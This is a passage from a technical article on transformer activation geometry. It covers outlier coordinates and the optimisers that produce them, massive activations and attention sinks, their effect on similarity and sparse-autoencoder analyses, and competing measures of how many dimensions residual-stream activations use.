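$$\mathrm{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}.$$

If feature directions have no preferred alignment with the axes, each feature contributes coordinates that look like Gaussian samples. Sums of Gaussian samples are also Gaussian, and a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis is very sensitive to outliers because it depends on the fourth power of each coordinate's deviation from the mean. Among 1,280 Gaussian coordinates, one at 20 times the typical size raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 74.

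A kurtosis above 3 indicates a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, because features aligned with the axes could happen to have Gaussian values. Averaged over many tokens, the kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3. The heavy tails were therefore specific to the basis in which the computer stores the model.

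They then tested whether LayerNorm was the cause, since it subtracts the mean and has a separate gain for each coordinate. They trained a model with RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, and a single gain shared by all coordinates. It performed as well as the original, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

The next possible explanation was floating-point arithmetic. A computer loses precision when it adds a small number to a large one, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues tested this by multiplying random rotations into the weights of the trained RMSNorm model. The loss rose slightly on average, by much less than it varied between training runs with different random seeds, so the trained model did not depend on its original axes.

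Rounding could still matter during training, when gradients span many orders of magnitude. (A gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight.) To test this, two more models were trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. One model used a single shared rotation, so all blocks used one basis and the stream used another. The other used an independent rotation for each read and write, so no two blocks used the same basis. After about a billion tokens, both models performed essentially as well as the original.

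In both models, the stream itself had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. Elhage and colleagues also measured the vectors after rotating them into the basis of the feed-forward blocks. In the model with a shared rotation, these vectors had tails about as heavy as the original model's. In the model with independent rotations, the tails were slight and appeared mostly in the early layers. The outliers therefore appear in the basis in which the blocks store their weights, and they become large only when many blocks share that basis.

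This suggested that the cause was Adam, the optimiser Elhage and colleagues used, which treats each stored weight separately. They reached this provisional conclusion by elimination and did not train a model with a different optimiser, so some unidentified mechanism could still have been responsible.

### How Adam depends on the axes

The simplest optimiser, gradient descent, changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m of the gradient and v of its square, and takes the step

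$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon},$$

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. Dividing by √v gives weights with consistently small gradients much larger steps than they would otherwise get.

Unlike gradient descent, Adam moves in a direction that depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two weights have a first gradient of (3, 4). Gradient descent moves them along (3, 4). On Adam's first step, √v is the absolute value of the gradient, so Adam moves them along (1, 1). Measured along the perpendicular axes (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the same gradient is (5, 0). Adam would then move along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates.

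In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) traces the difference to the squaring, which does not commute with rotation. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed exactly the same function, although one had rotated query and key matrices (the matrices an attention head uses to compare tokens). After one step of Adam, the two models differed by about 10,000 times as much as rounding error could explain. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. Under plain gradient descent, the two models differed only by rounding error. The rotation was inside the attention heads and not in the residual stream, so the experiment confirms how Adam breaks a symmetry but does not show that Adam causes outliers.

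A small-scale replication of Anthropic's finding made the missing comparison directly, using a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple synthetic children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with gradient descent plus momentum, which also respects rotations. Gradient descent with momentum needed about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss, so repeating the comparison in a large model would take a great deal of compute.

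Adam's dependence on the axes does not explain why it makes a few coordinates so large. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) partly explains this. It compares weight decay in Pythia-410m with the gradient's force on the weights that write to the largest coordinates. The raw force amounted to a growth rate of about 0.0001, against a decay coefficient of 0.01, so weight decay should have shrunk these coordinates. But Adam divides the gradient by √v, and a small but persistent gradient has a small v, so the force after this division was stronger than the decay.

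Chance appears to determine which coordinates grow large. McClendon and colleagues examined three versions of the same model trained from different random seeds and found no overlap between their three largest coordinates. This fits Singh's observation that reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs does not affect Adam. Adam favours the coordinate axes over other directions, but it does not favour any one axis over the others.

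### Evidence from other optimisers

If Adam's dependence on the axes were the whole cause, any optimiser that respects rotations should prevent outliers. The evidence for this is mixed.

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) tests optimisers that rotate the weights before rescaling them, such as SOAP, which applies Adam in a basis computed from recent gradients. The paper measures outliers by the kurtosis of the coordinates' average sizes over many inputs, which is at its minimum of 1 when all coordinates are equally large. In a model with 125 million parameters, switching from Adam to SOAP lowered the kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1. Raising Adam's ε, which makes it less adaptive, also reduced outliers, as did lowering the learning rate.

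Like Anthropic, He and colleagues found outliers with every kind of normalisation they tried, including one with no gains. When they replaced normalisation with other ways of keeping training stable, the kurtosis under Adam fell from 61.4 to 12.0. Making the same change and training with SOAP lowered it to 1.2. They concluded that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalisation and an optimiser that rescales each weight separately.

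Park and colleagues tested a different optimiser, Muon. Muon decomposes the running average of a weight matrix's gradient into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and a second rotation. It then drops the stretch and uses the rest as its step, so rotating the gradient just rotates the step. Muon users usually train the embeddings with Adam for speed, so Park and colleagues added a learned matrix next to the embeddings to spread out any outliers from them. They also replaced the separate gains in each normalisation with a single one. The table gives the excess kurtosis of models with 1.4 billion parameters after training on 100 billion tokens.

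| Training set-up | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for the embeddings as well | 361.35 |
| Muon with one of the two other changes | 66.69 or 703.23 |
| Muon with both other changes | 0.04 |

With all the changes, excess kurtosis stayed close to zero even when Park and colleagues trained for a trillion tokens. So a language model of practical size can learn without outliers. But changing the optimiser for most of the weights had very little effect by itself.

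This seems to conflict with the finding that sharing or removing the gains does not help under Adam, but both results can hold if outliers have several sources and any one of them is enough. Removing the separate gains would then change nothing as long as Adam trains every matrix. Training most matrices with another optimizer would also have little effect, because the separate gains and the Adam-trained embeddings remain. Park and colleagues observe that outliers that form anywhere in the network tend to spread through the rest of it.

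In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models with six optimisers and compared the largest coordinate with the median one in the vector that enters the unembedding matrix. Muon gave the lowest ratio and Shampoo the highest, above Adam's, although by Singh's analysis Shampoo respects rotations just as Muon does. Singh and colleagues had also found few outliers in a 130-million-parameter model trained with a close relative of Shampoo. An optimiser's symmetry is therefore not enough to determine how even the coordinates will be everywhere in the network.

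Large coordinates may also be useful. When the model normalises a vector, a coordinate that dominates the vector's length shrinks all the others, so the model can use it to reduce a token's whole signal. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that a mixture-of-experts model with 24 billion parameters kept its activations consistently small when it had explicit gates for this kind of rescaling. If large coordinates do serve this purpose, some outliers would be worth learning under any optimiser, and the choice of optimiser would mainly affect whether they sit on single coordinates.

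The question matters for current models because many developers have partly moved from Adam to Muon. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 were all trained with Muon. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) surveys 28 leading language models and finds that every disclosed optimiser is a variant of Adam or Muon, and that the Muon variants still use Adam for some parameters. The second row of Park and colleagues' table suggests that even this limited use of Adam could leave a strongly privileged basis.

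### A privileged basis that is still dense

A privileged basis would undermine the case for density only if it also made many coordinates zero. High kurtosis alone cannot rule this out, because a sparse vector and a dense one with a few outliers can have the same kurtosis. A vector with 90% zeros and Gaussian values elsewhere, for example, has a kurtosis of 30. But the argument from cancellation does not depend on the optimiser. Adam changes the sizes of the weights, yet the blocks still add non-zero numbers to every coordinate, and these would have to cancel exactly to give zero. In Anthropic's model, at least 95% of the coordinates in a typical layer never held an outlier, and they were not zero either.

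The 1/√d estimate is a good guide for features that have no particular alignment with the coordinate axes. Some features evidently do have such an alignment, with far more than 1/√d of their length in a few coordinates. Those coordinates deserve individual attention, though none would if the residual stream were perfectly symmetric.

Outliers also lower approximate density because they raise the root mean square to which the other entries are compared. If one of 1,280 Gaussian coordinates is 20 times the typical size, the share above half the root mean square drops from 62% to about 57%. Some models have massive activations, which are coordinates hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical for the same vector. If one coordinate in a vector of 4,096 were 1,000 times the typical size, no other coordinate would come near half the root mean square, but the exact density would still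 be 100%.

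## Very large coordinates and the tokens that break the pattern

On a few tokens, most often the first one in a text, a handful of residual stream coordinates can be thousands of times larger than the rest. The raw vectors of these tokens contain no zeros, but the normalised copies that the blocks read are almost sparse and almost identical across these tokens. One of these vectors can also distort statistics computed over thousands of ordinary tokens.

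### What counts as massive

The usual criterion comes from the 2024 paper *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. A coordinate counts as a massive activation if its absolute value is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same vector. If the median is 0.5, for example, the coordinate's absolute value has to exceed 500. The outliers that Elhage and colleagues counted in Anthropic's model only had to exceed 6. McClendon and colleagues point out that the absolute threshold doesn't suit small models, which show the same pattern at lower values.

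Massive activations occur only on particular tokens, unlike outlier dimensions, which are coordinates with extreme values on most tokens. In many models, massive activations have disappeared by the last layer. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studies outlier dimensions in the last layer of many models and finds that they push predictions towards frequent words. When a rarer word fits better, the other coordinates can together outweigh the outlier dimensions.

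In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Tian and colleagues ran 24 checkpoints (saved versions of models) from eight open families on the same 5,000 text samples, about 19.5 million tokens. They report that 20 of the 24 pass the criterion. For some of them, the table gives the largest value in a vector and the median of that same vector.

| Model | Largest value | Median | Ratio (approx.) | Passes |
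|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,000 | yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,200 | yes |
| Qwen3 32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,800 | yes |
| Qwen3 8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,600 | yes |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 | 2,600 | yes |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 570 | no |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 | no |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 132 | 0.719 | 180 | no |

Qwen2.5 1.5B fails because its typical coordinates are also large, while the three Qwen3.5 models that fail have comparatively small peaks. The count of 20 may be slightly too high, because two of the models that pass have low ratios of published peak to median, only about 59 for Gemma 2 2B and 742 for Qwen3.5 27B.

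Within a family, larger models usually have larger peaks, but the differences between families are much greater. The two Qwen models whose names end in "A3B", both mixture-of-experts models, have peaks 14 and 23 times lower than those of ordinary models of similar size from the same families. With only two pairs, differences in training could also explain the gap. Another mixture-of-experts model, gpt-oss-20b, has the second-highest peak in the table. In 22 of the 24 models, the largest value in the network was in the residual stream, not inside a block.

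### How a spike forms

Sun and colleagues traced these spikes through Llama and Qwen models. An early feed-forward block adds extreme values to a few coordinates, and the residual sum carries them through the middle layers. Near the end, one or more blocks add values of about the same size and the opposite sign, which brings the coordinates back to normal. In Qwen3 8B, block 14 of 72 adds the spike, and blocks 70 and 72 remove it. The values that the blocks in between add to these coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike.

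The amplification comes from SwiGLU's multiplication of two projections of the block's input. SiLU, which acts on one of them, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, and on spike tokens it has very little effect. The block's output at coordinate k is therefore approximately

$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i \cdot \tilde h)(u_i \cdot \tilde h),$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalised input, $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the two weight vectors of neuron i, and $D_{ki}$ is the weight from that neuron to coordinate k. Every term contains the input twice, so the output is quadratic in the input. For the coordinates that spike, one input direction s accounts for most of the sum, which reduces to

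$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2.$$

Here s has length one and $\lambda_k$ is a fixed gain. In a model of width 4,096, a normalised vector has length 64. If it points in a random direction, its dot product with s is typically about 1, and the output is about $\lambda_k$. If its cosine with s is 0.9, the dot product is 57.6 and the output is about 3,300 times $\lambda_k$, so only tokens whose vectors align closely with s receive a spike.

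Almost any token lines up with s when it comes first in a text. Sun and colleagues placed every vocabulary item at the start of a text in seven models, and over 98% of the items produced a spike in each model. In Llama 3 8B, 127,956 of 128,256 did. Most of the exceptions are rare characters whose embeddings have hardly changed since the start of training. The same items seldom spike at later positions. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its attention weight on itself is one in every head. Its attention output is then a fixed linear function of its own vector, which the early layers can use to move nearly any token towards s. Full stops and newlines can reach the same state because they attend mostly to themselves in many early heads.

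In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that spikes arise abruptly in one layer. In Qwen3 4B, the normalisation before that layer's feed-forward block has learned gains that enlarge the first token more than others, and the block then amplifies it much further. In Chen and colleagues' survey, however, the peaks in Gemma and Qwen3.5 models grew more gradually with depth.

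### Why later blocks leave it alone

Any block after the spike could subtract it, yet it persists through most of the network. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly blocks read and write each coordinate in four models with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters. The weights on the spike coordinates were unusually small in the matrices that read the stream, most clearly in the feed-forward blocks and in the queries and values of attention, but not in the matrices that write to it. A block that hardly reads a coordinate cannot easily correct it, but it can still add to it. A feed-forward block can even add a very large value, because the direction s that triggers the spike need not point along the coordinate that receives it.

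The weak reading appeared after about 2,300 training steps, and the strong amplification after about 4,500. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then trained versions of a 1.28-billion-parameter model in which some of the reading matrices could not read any coordinate weakly. Doing this in the feed-forward blocks reduced the largest activation from about 2,270 to 681, but the model still developed 11 spike coordinates, and attention still read them weakly. The intervention also froze the matrices at random values, so part of the reduction may have come from the loss of trainable weights.

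The two accounts differ on the trigger. Sun and colleagues found nearly the same direction s for all spike coordinates in Llama 2 7B, which would explain why the coordinates spike together and in fixed proportions. In the 1.28-billion-parameter model, the typical absolute cosine between the directions for different spike coordinates was 0.53, only slightly above the 0.46 for ordinary coordinates. The spike coordinates stood out for their gain instead. A shared trigger may therefore occur only in some models.

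### Dense before normalisation, nearly sparse after it

Suppose two spike tokens in a model of width four have the vectors

a = (4000, 3000, 1, −2) and b = (4000, 3000, −3, 1).

Neither has any zeros, and their last two coordinates are quite different. Both have a length of almost exactly 5,000. RMSNorm multiplies each by √4/5,000, or 0.0004, which gives

(1.6, 1.2, 0.0004, −0.0008) and (1.6, 1.2, −0.0012, 0.0004).

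Both normalised vectors are close to (1.6, 1.2, 0, 0), but their exact density is still 100%. In a vector of width 4,096 with the same two spikes and all other coordinates around 1, the spikes would normalise to about 51 and 38, and the rest to about 0.013.

Spike coordinates keep nearly the same proportions to one another in every spike token, so the blocks receive almost the same input for each of these tokens. Sun and colleagues confirmed this in Llama 2 7B, where the vectors of different spike tokens varied before the amplifying block but pointed in nearly the same direction after it. Shi and colleagues found the same stability across unrelated texts in Qwen3 4B. That model doesn't add a special start token, so the constant direction cannot simply come from a constant embedding.

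The small coordinates remain in the unnormalised stream. If a late block adds (−3998, −3001, 0, 0) to the first vector, the result is (2, −1, 1, −2), which normalises to about (1.26, −0.63, 0.63, −1.26). The last two coordinates of the next block's input are then again similar in size to the first two. But while the spike lasts, a block's output depends very little on which spike token it is processing.

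This constancy helps produce attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. A head compares the current token's query vector with a key vector for each available token. The keys of spike tokens hardly vary, so a head can learn queries that match them by default. The head can then attend to them when no other token is relevant.

### Training models without spikes

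Sun and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens each to find out which parts of the design cause spikes. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are among the heads.

| Design | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Linear feed-forward blocks | 688 | 58.9% | 12.5 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
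| Sandwich and query-key normalisation | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Attention with a gate for each output coordinate | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |

Sandwich normalisation also normalises a block's output before adding it to the stream, so no block can add an arbitrarily large value. The query-key version normalises only the queries and keys among the attention inputs. DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a bounded function applied to each coordinate separately, so one large coordinate can no longer shrink the others. All three changes remove most of the spike without making predictions worse, yet attention sinks remain common, so spikes are not necessary for sinks.

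SwiGLU isn't necessary for spikes either. Models with linear feed-forward blocks, or no feed-forward blocks, still developed activations above 600 by accumulating them over several layers. Weight decay strongly affects the size of spikes. In McClendon and colleagues' experiments, the peak was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay coefficient.

These results support the view that massive activations are an artefact of a common architecture. Sun and colleagues trace them to normalising a block's input but not its output. Avoiding them can also make training more efficient. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a penalty on extreme values, called TWEO, that makes eight-bit training work where it otherwise fails, with 36% higher throughput than 16-bit training.

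### A protected channel, and the case for a function

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested a different version of the artefact hypothesis. The residual stream serves as both working memory and the source of the model's prediction, and spikes might help the model perform these conflicting roles. Vemula gave models two streams. Blocks could write to and erase from the first but only append to the second, which alone supplied the final prediction.

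In models with 160 and 290 million parameters, an outlier on a fixed coordinate appeared in the protected stream too. In the larger model, this coordinate was 3.36 times as large on the first token as on average. A stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream raised this ratio to 4.69. Vemula concludes that the outlier has a function because the model rebuilds it in whichever stream it uses for its answer.

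However, the experiment provides little evidence about massive activations. Averaged over tokens, the largest coordinate was 7 times the median in the protected stream and 28 times the median in the standard model, whereas the usual criterion is a ratio of 1,000 within a single vector. The standard model's outlier was also no larger on the first token than elsewhere, so it behaved more like an outlier dimension. Vemula trained only one model per configuration. The new architecture still normalised each block's input but not its output, the arrangement to which Sun and colleagues attribute spikes. The experiment therefore rules out one explanation of spikes as an artefact but does not test theirs.

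Removing spikes from models that already have them gives better evidence that the spikes serve a function. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) set the six largest activations in Pythia 160M to zero, which cut its accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%. Zeroing six random activations left it at 40.6%. They also cite the 2024 paper's finding that replacing massive activations with their average over many texts does almost no harm. Together, the two results suggest that the model uses these activations as constants rather than to carry information about the text.

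Researchers have proposed several explanations of what the constants do. Fahradyan and colleagues found that spikes appear during training at about the same time as resistance to small, deliberately harmful changes in the input, including in image networks that are not transformers. They propose that a large coordinate moves an activation away from the points where neurons switch on or off, so a small change has less effect.

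McClendon and colleagues tested another proposal, that spikes protect training from excessive gradients. Many later tokens attend to the first one, so it receives gradients from all of them, and normalisation divides these gradients by the vector's root mean square. In their 51-million-parameter model, the gradient shrank in proportion as the root mean square grew. But removing the largest coordinate changed the root mean square by only about 5%, so the protection depended on all the large coordinates together.

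A third proposal is that spikes support attention, and the results in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) fit it well. Hybrid models replace most ordinary attention layers with linear attention, which takes less compute. When ordinary attention layers are rare, isolated spikes appear just before them. As these layers become more frequent, the spikes join into a continuous plateau.

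The evidence favours a combination of the two readings: spikes are useful in standard transformers, and a trained model can depend on them, but a different design can perform the same function without them. The gated models in Sun and colleagues' table had few sinks and small peaks, presumably because the gates let each head reduce its own output directly.

### How a few coordinates mislead an analysis

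Cosine similarity is the usual way to compare two activations. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. The vectors a and b from the example have a cosine similarity of 0.9999995, which reflects only the two spike coordinates that all spike tokens have in common. Without those coordinates, the vectors are (1, −2) and (−3, 1), and their cosine similarity is −0.71.

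Outlier dimensions have the same effect on ordinary tokens. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) called them "rogue dimensions" and studied them in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, early transformers of width 768. In two late layers of XLNet, one coordinate accounted for over 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. After one coordinate was removed from XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variation in the original ones. But setting the dominant coordinates in the last layers of XLNet and GPT-2 to zero hardly changed the models' predictions.

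More recent work confirms the problem but finds that its severity varies. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, one coordinate holds 41% of the variance and random pairs of sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.996. BGE-large, a model trained to represent whole sentences, spreads its values much more evenly. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest coordinate holds about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models.

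Massive activations can distort variance even more, although they affect far fewer tokens. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound on the distortion in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. Let M be the squared length of one spike vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the other vectors. The spike vector's direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length, and the leading direction accounts for at least as much. For one spike vector of length 5,000 among 999 ordinary vectors of length 64, the leading direction's share is at least 85.9%.

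Removing the first feed-forward block's contribution to the start token in Llama 3 8B kept the length of that token's activation vector within twice that of the other tokens. An entropy measure of how many directions the activations occupy also stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits rather than falling to 0.02.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the share of variance along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. In GPT-2 it was 96.7%, and leaving out the first token of each text reduced it to 3.9%. In Gemma 2 2B it was about 9% with or without the first token. In Llama 3.1 8B without an added start token, it fell only from 98.2% to 91.3%, probably because some later tokens also have very large coordinates.

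The distortion also affects methods trained on the activations. Two sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M with different random seeds shared 4% of their top 50 features. With one principal component removed from the activations, they shared 86%.

### Remedies

Leaving out the first token is the simplest remedy, but the Llama result shows that it can fail. Leaving out every token whose vector is unusually long should be more reliable, since it also removes full stops and newlines that have spikes.

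Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising to deal with outlier dimensions, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They compared the resulting cosines with human judgements of word similarity. Standardising gave the most consistent improvement, in all but the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also had very high variance. Comparing the coordinates' ranks instead of their values helped in every layer, though often by less.

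Clipping limits extreme values without removing tokens or coordinates. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* clips the five coordinates with the highest variance to within three standard deviations of their means.

Both standardising and clipping work poorly if spike tokens remain in the data, because spikes inflate the standard deviation. Suppose a coordinate is 4,000 on one token in a thousand and around 1 in size on the others. Its standard deviation is about 126, so clipping at three standard deviations still leaves the spike at about 380. Standardising shrinks the ordinary values to less than a hundredth of a standard deviation, which nearly erases whatever they encode, while the spike stays more than 30 standard deviations from the mean. It is therefore better to remove the spike tokens before computing the means and standard deviations.

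## How many dimensions the activations use

Llama 3.1 8B stores 4,096 numbers per token at every layer. Published estimates of how many dimensions its activations use range from about 7 to about 3,600, largely because they measure different things.

The model's design fixes the width. The spread of variance describes how evenly the activations of many tokens vary along different straight directions. The local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways an activation can move while staying among the other activations. Output sensitivity is the number of directions in which a small change to an activation noticeably affects what the model's later layers compute.

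For points on a circle inside a 4,096-dimensional space, the number of dimensions depends on the measure used. The width is 4,096, but the variance is spread over two directions because a circle lies in a plane. The local dimension is one, since a point can only move along the circle. If every later block read only the horizontal position, the output would be sensitive to one direction, however the points were arranged.

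### The spread of variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It subtracts the mean vector, finds the direction with the greatest variance, then finds the direction with the greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. For example, the activations (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have a mean of zero. Their variance is 9 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 1 along the other diagonal, so the first component accounts for 90% of the total variance, even though no activation has a zero coordinate.

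Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances along the components. The participation ratio turns them into a single number:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio is k. In the example it is 10²/(81 + 1), or about 1.2.

Effective rank starts from the singular values σ₁, …, σ_d of the centred activation matrix, which has one row per token. They are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so they stand in the ratio 3 to 1 in the example. One converts them into shares p_i that add up to one and takes the exponential of the shares' entropy:

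$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j} \quad\text{or}\quad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

Both versions are called effective rank. The plain version uses the singular values themselves, which gives shares of 75% and 25% in the example and an effective rank of 1.75. The squared version uses shares of variance, 90% and 10%, and gives a lower result, 1.38, because squaring gives strong directions more weight.

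The choice can change the answer completely when there are a thousand directions, though it hardly matters with two. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1,000 and the other 999 each have a variance of 1. An outlier dimension can produce this pattern in activations whose variance is otherwise equal in every direction.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Width | 1,000 |
| Stable rank (total variance divided by the largest) | 2.0 |
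| Participation ratio | 4.0 |
| Effective rank, squared singular values | 63 |
| Effective rank, plain singular values | 927 |
| Components needed for 90% of the variance | 801 |
| Variance held by the first 30 components | 51% |

The total variance is 1,999, so the participation ratio is 1,999²/(1,000² + 999), or about 4. The strong direction has half the variance, so it dominates the squared effective rank. Its share in the plain version is only about 3%, because its singular value is 31.6 and the other 999 directions each have a singular value of 1. Reaching 90% of the variance takes the strong direction and 800 of the others.

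From smallest to largest, the four measures are always the stable rank, the participation ratio, the squared effective rank and the plain effective rank. They are equal only if all the directions in use have the same variance. Removing the strong direction here would make all four equal to 999. A participation ratio of 4 therefore correctly indicates that a few directions dominate these activations, but it is a very poor estimate of how many directions have any variance.

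Centring the activations can affect the measured dimension as much as the choice of formula. If activations vary along 1,000 directions with a variance of 1 in each, their participation ratio is 1,000. Adding the same vector of length 100 to every activation doesn't change this result under PCA, which subtracts the mean. Without centring, the mean square along that vector's direction is 10,001, and the participation ratio falls to 1.2.

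The number of samples also sets a ceiling. For independent Gaussian samples, the measured participation ratio is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}} + \frac{1}{n},$$

where n is the number of samples. Perfectly even activations of width 4,096 would give about 212 from 224 samples.

### Estimating local dimension from neighbours

Unlike all the measures so far, the TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours") estimator doesn't assume that the activations vary along straight lines. For each activation, it computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ is the distance to the nearest other activation and r₂ is the distance to the second nearest.

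If the points have roughly constant density near the activation, the number of points within a distance r grows as r^d, where d is now the local dimension. The chance that the nearest neighbour lies within a fraction x of the distance to the second is then x^d, so the chance that μ exceeds m is m^(−d). This makes ln μ an exponential variable with a mean of 1/d. Averaging over n activations and inverting gives

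$$d = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \mu_i}.$$

On a line, an activation's second-nearest neighbour is typically twice as far away as its nearest, but in 12 dimensions it is typically only 6% farther. If four activations have second-to-first distance ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.02 and 1.20, their natural logarithms add up to 0.346, and the estimated dimension is 4/0.346, or about 12.

A curve can have a local dimension of one and still spread its variance evenly over any number of directions. The points (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 500t, sin 500t), with t running evenly from 0 to 2π, have the same variance along 1,000 perpendicular directions. Every linear measure in the table would give 1,000 except the last two, which are a component count and a percentage. But t alone determines each point, so TwoNN would give 1 with enough samples.

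The estimator is less accurate when the data are noisy or high-dimensional. A little noise in every coordinate can dominate the smallest distances and raise the estimate. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) therefore also uses GRIDE, which compares more distant neighbours, and a maximum-likelihood estimator that averages over several neighbours. High dimensions tend to lower the estimate, because even the nearest neighbour is far away and the density is unlikely to be constant over that distance. If 10,000 points fill a ball evenly, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour is about 46% of the ball's radius in 12 dimensions and 91% in 100 dimensions.

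### Why the published numbers differ

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge et al., 2026) found that the effective rank of the residual stream is around 90% of its width. But *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems* (Lee and Vijayan, 2026) found that 30 components held 40% to 90% of the variance in the six models it studied. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) reports participation ratios of only 2 to 7 for the directions most closely tied to the model's prediction. *Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026) found that local dimension tends to fall with depth while effective rank rises.

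| Study | Activations | Centring and outliers | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 10 million tokens of general text, from one layer at a time | centred; vectors dropped if their length is over 5 standard deviations from the mean | effective rank, plain | about 90% of the width |
| Lee and Vijayan | all tokens and layers, 200 prompts per task | each vector scaled to length one, then centred; no outliers dropped | variance in 30 components | 40–90% |
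| Guda | last token of 224 prompts | centred across prompts; no outlier removal reported | participation ratio | 2.3–7.2 near the prediction, 33–65 in the remainder |
| Gupta and Shenk | short prompts about decisions and events | none specified | TwoNN; effective rank, plain | local dimension of about 10–16, global rank rising with depth |

The figures of 90% and 30 components could both be true of the same activations. In the worked spectrum, the plain effective rank is 93% of the width, and the first 30 components hold 51% of the variance. The formula alone can explain much of the gap.

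The inputs widen the gap further. Lee and Vijayan's prompts all contain five pairs of words, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a question, with the same "Q:" and "A:" markers throughout, so the activations vary much less than on general text. Pooling the layers also matters because the average activation changes from layer to layer. In a model with 32 layers, these averages can differ along at most 31 directions, so thirty components could capture a great deal of variance that merely separates one layer from another.

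Lee and Vijayan also tested whether a few of these components affect the answers. They chose the three in which the answer token's position was most predictable from the question and separator tokens, and changed the last separator token along them in five layers. In three older models, the answer changed in at least 96% of trials, compared with 1% to 25% for equally large changes along the three least predictable components. Gemma 3 27B was less consistent, with rates of 70%, 72% and 9% on three tasks. The results show that a few directions can strongly affect the answers on a narrow task, but not that the model could work without the others.

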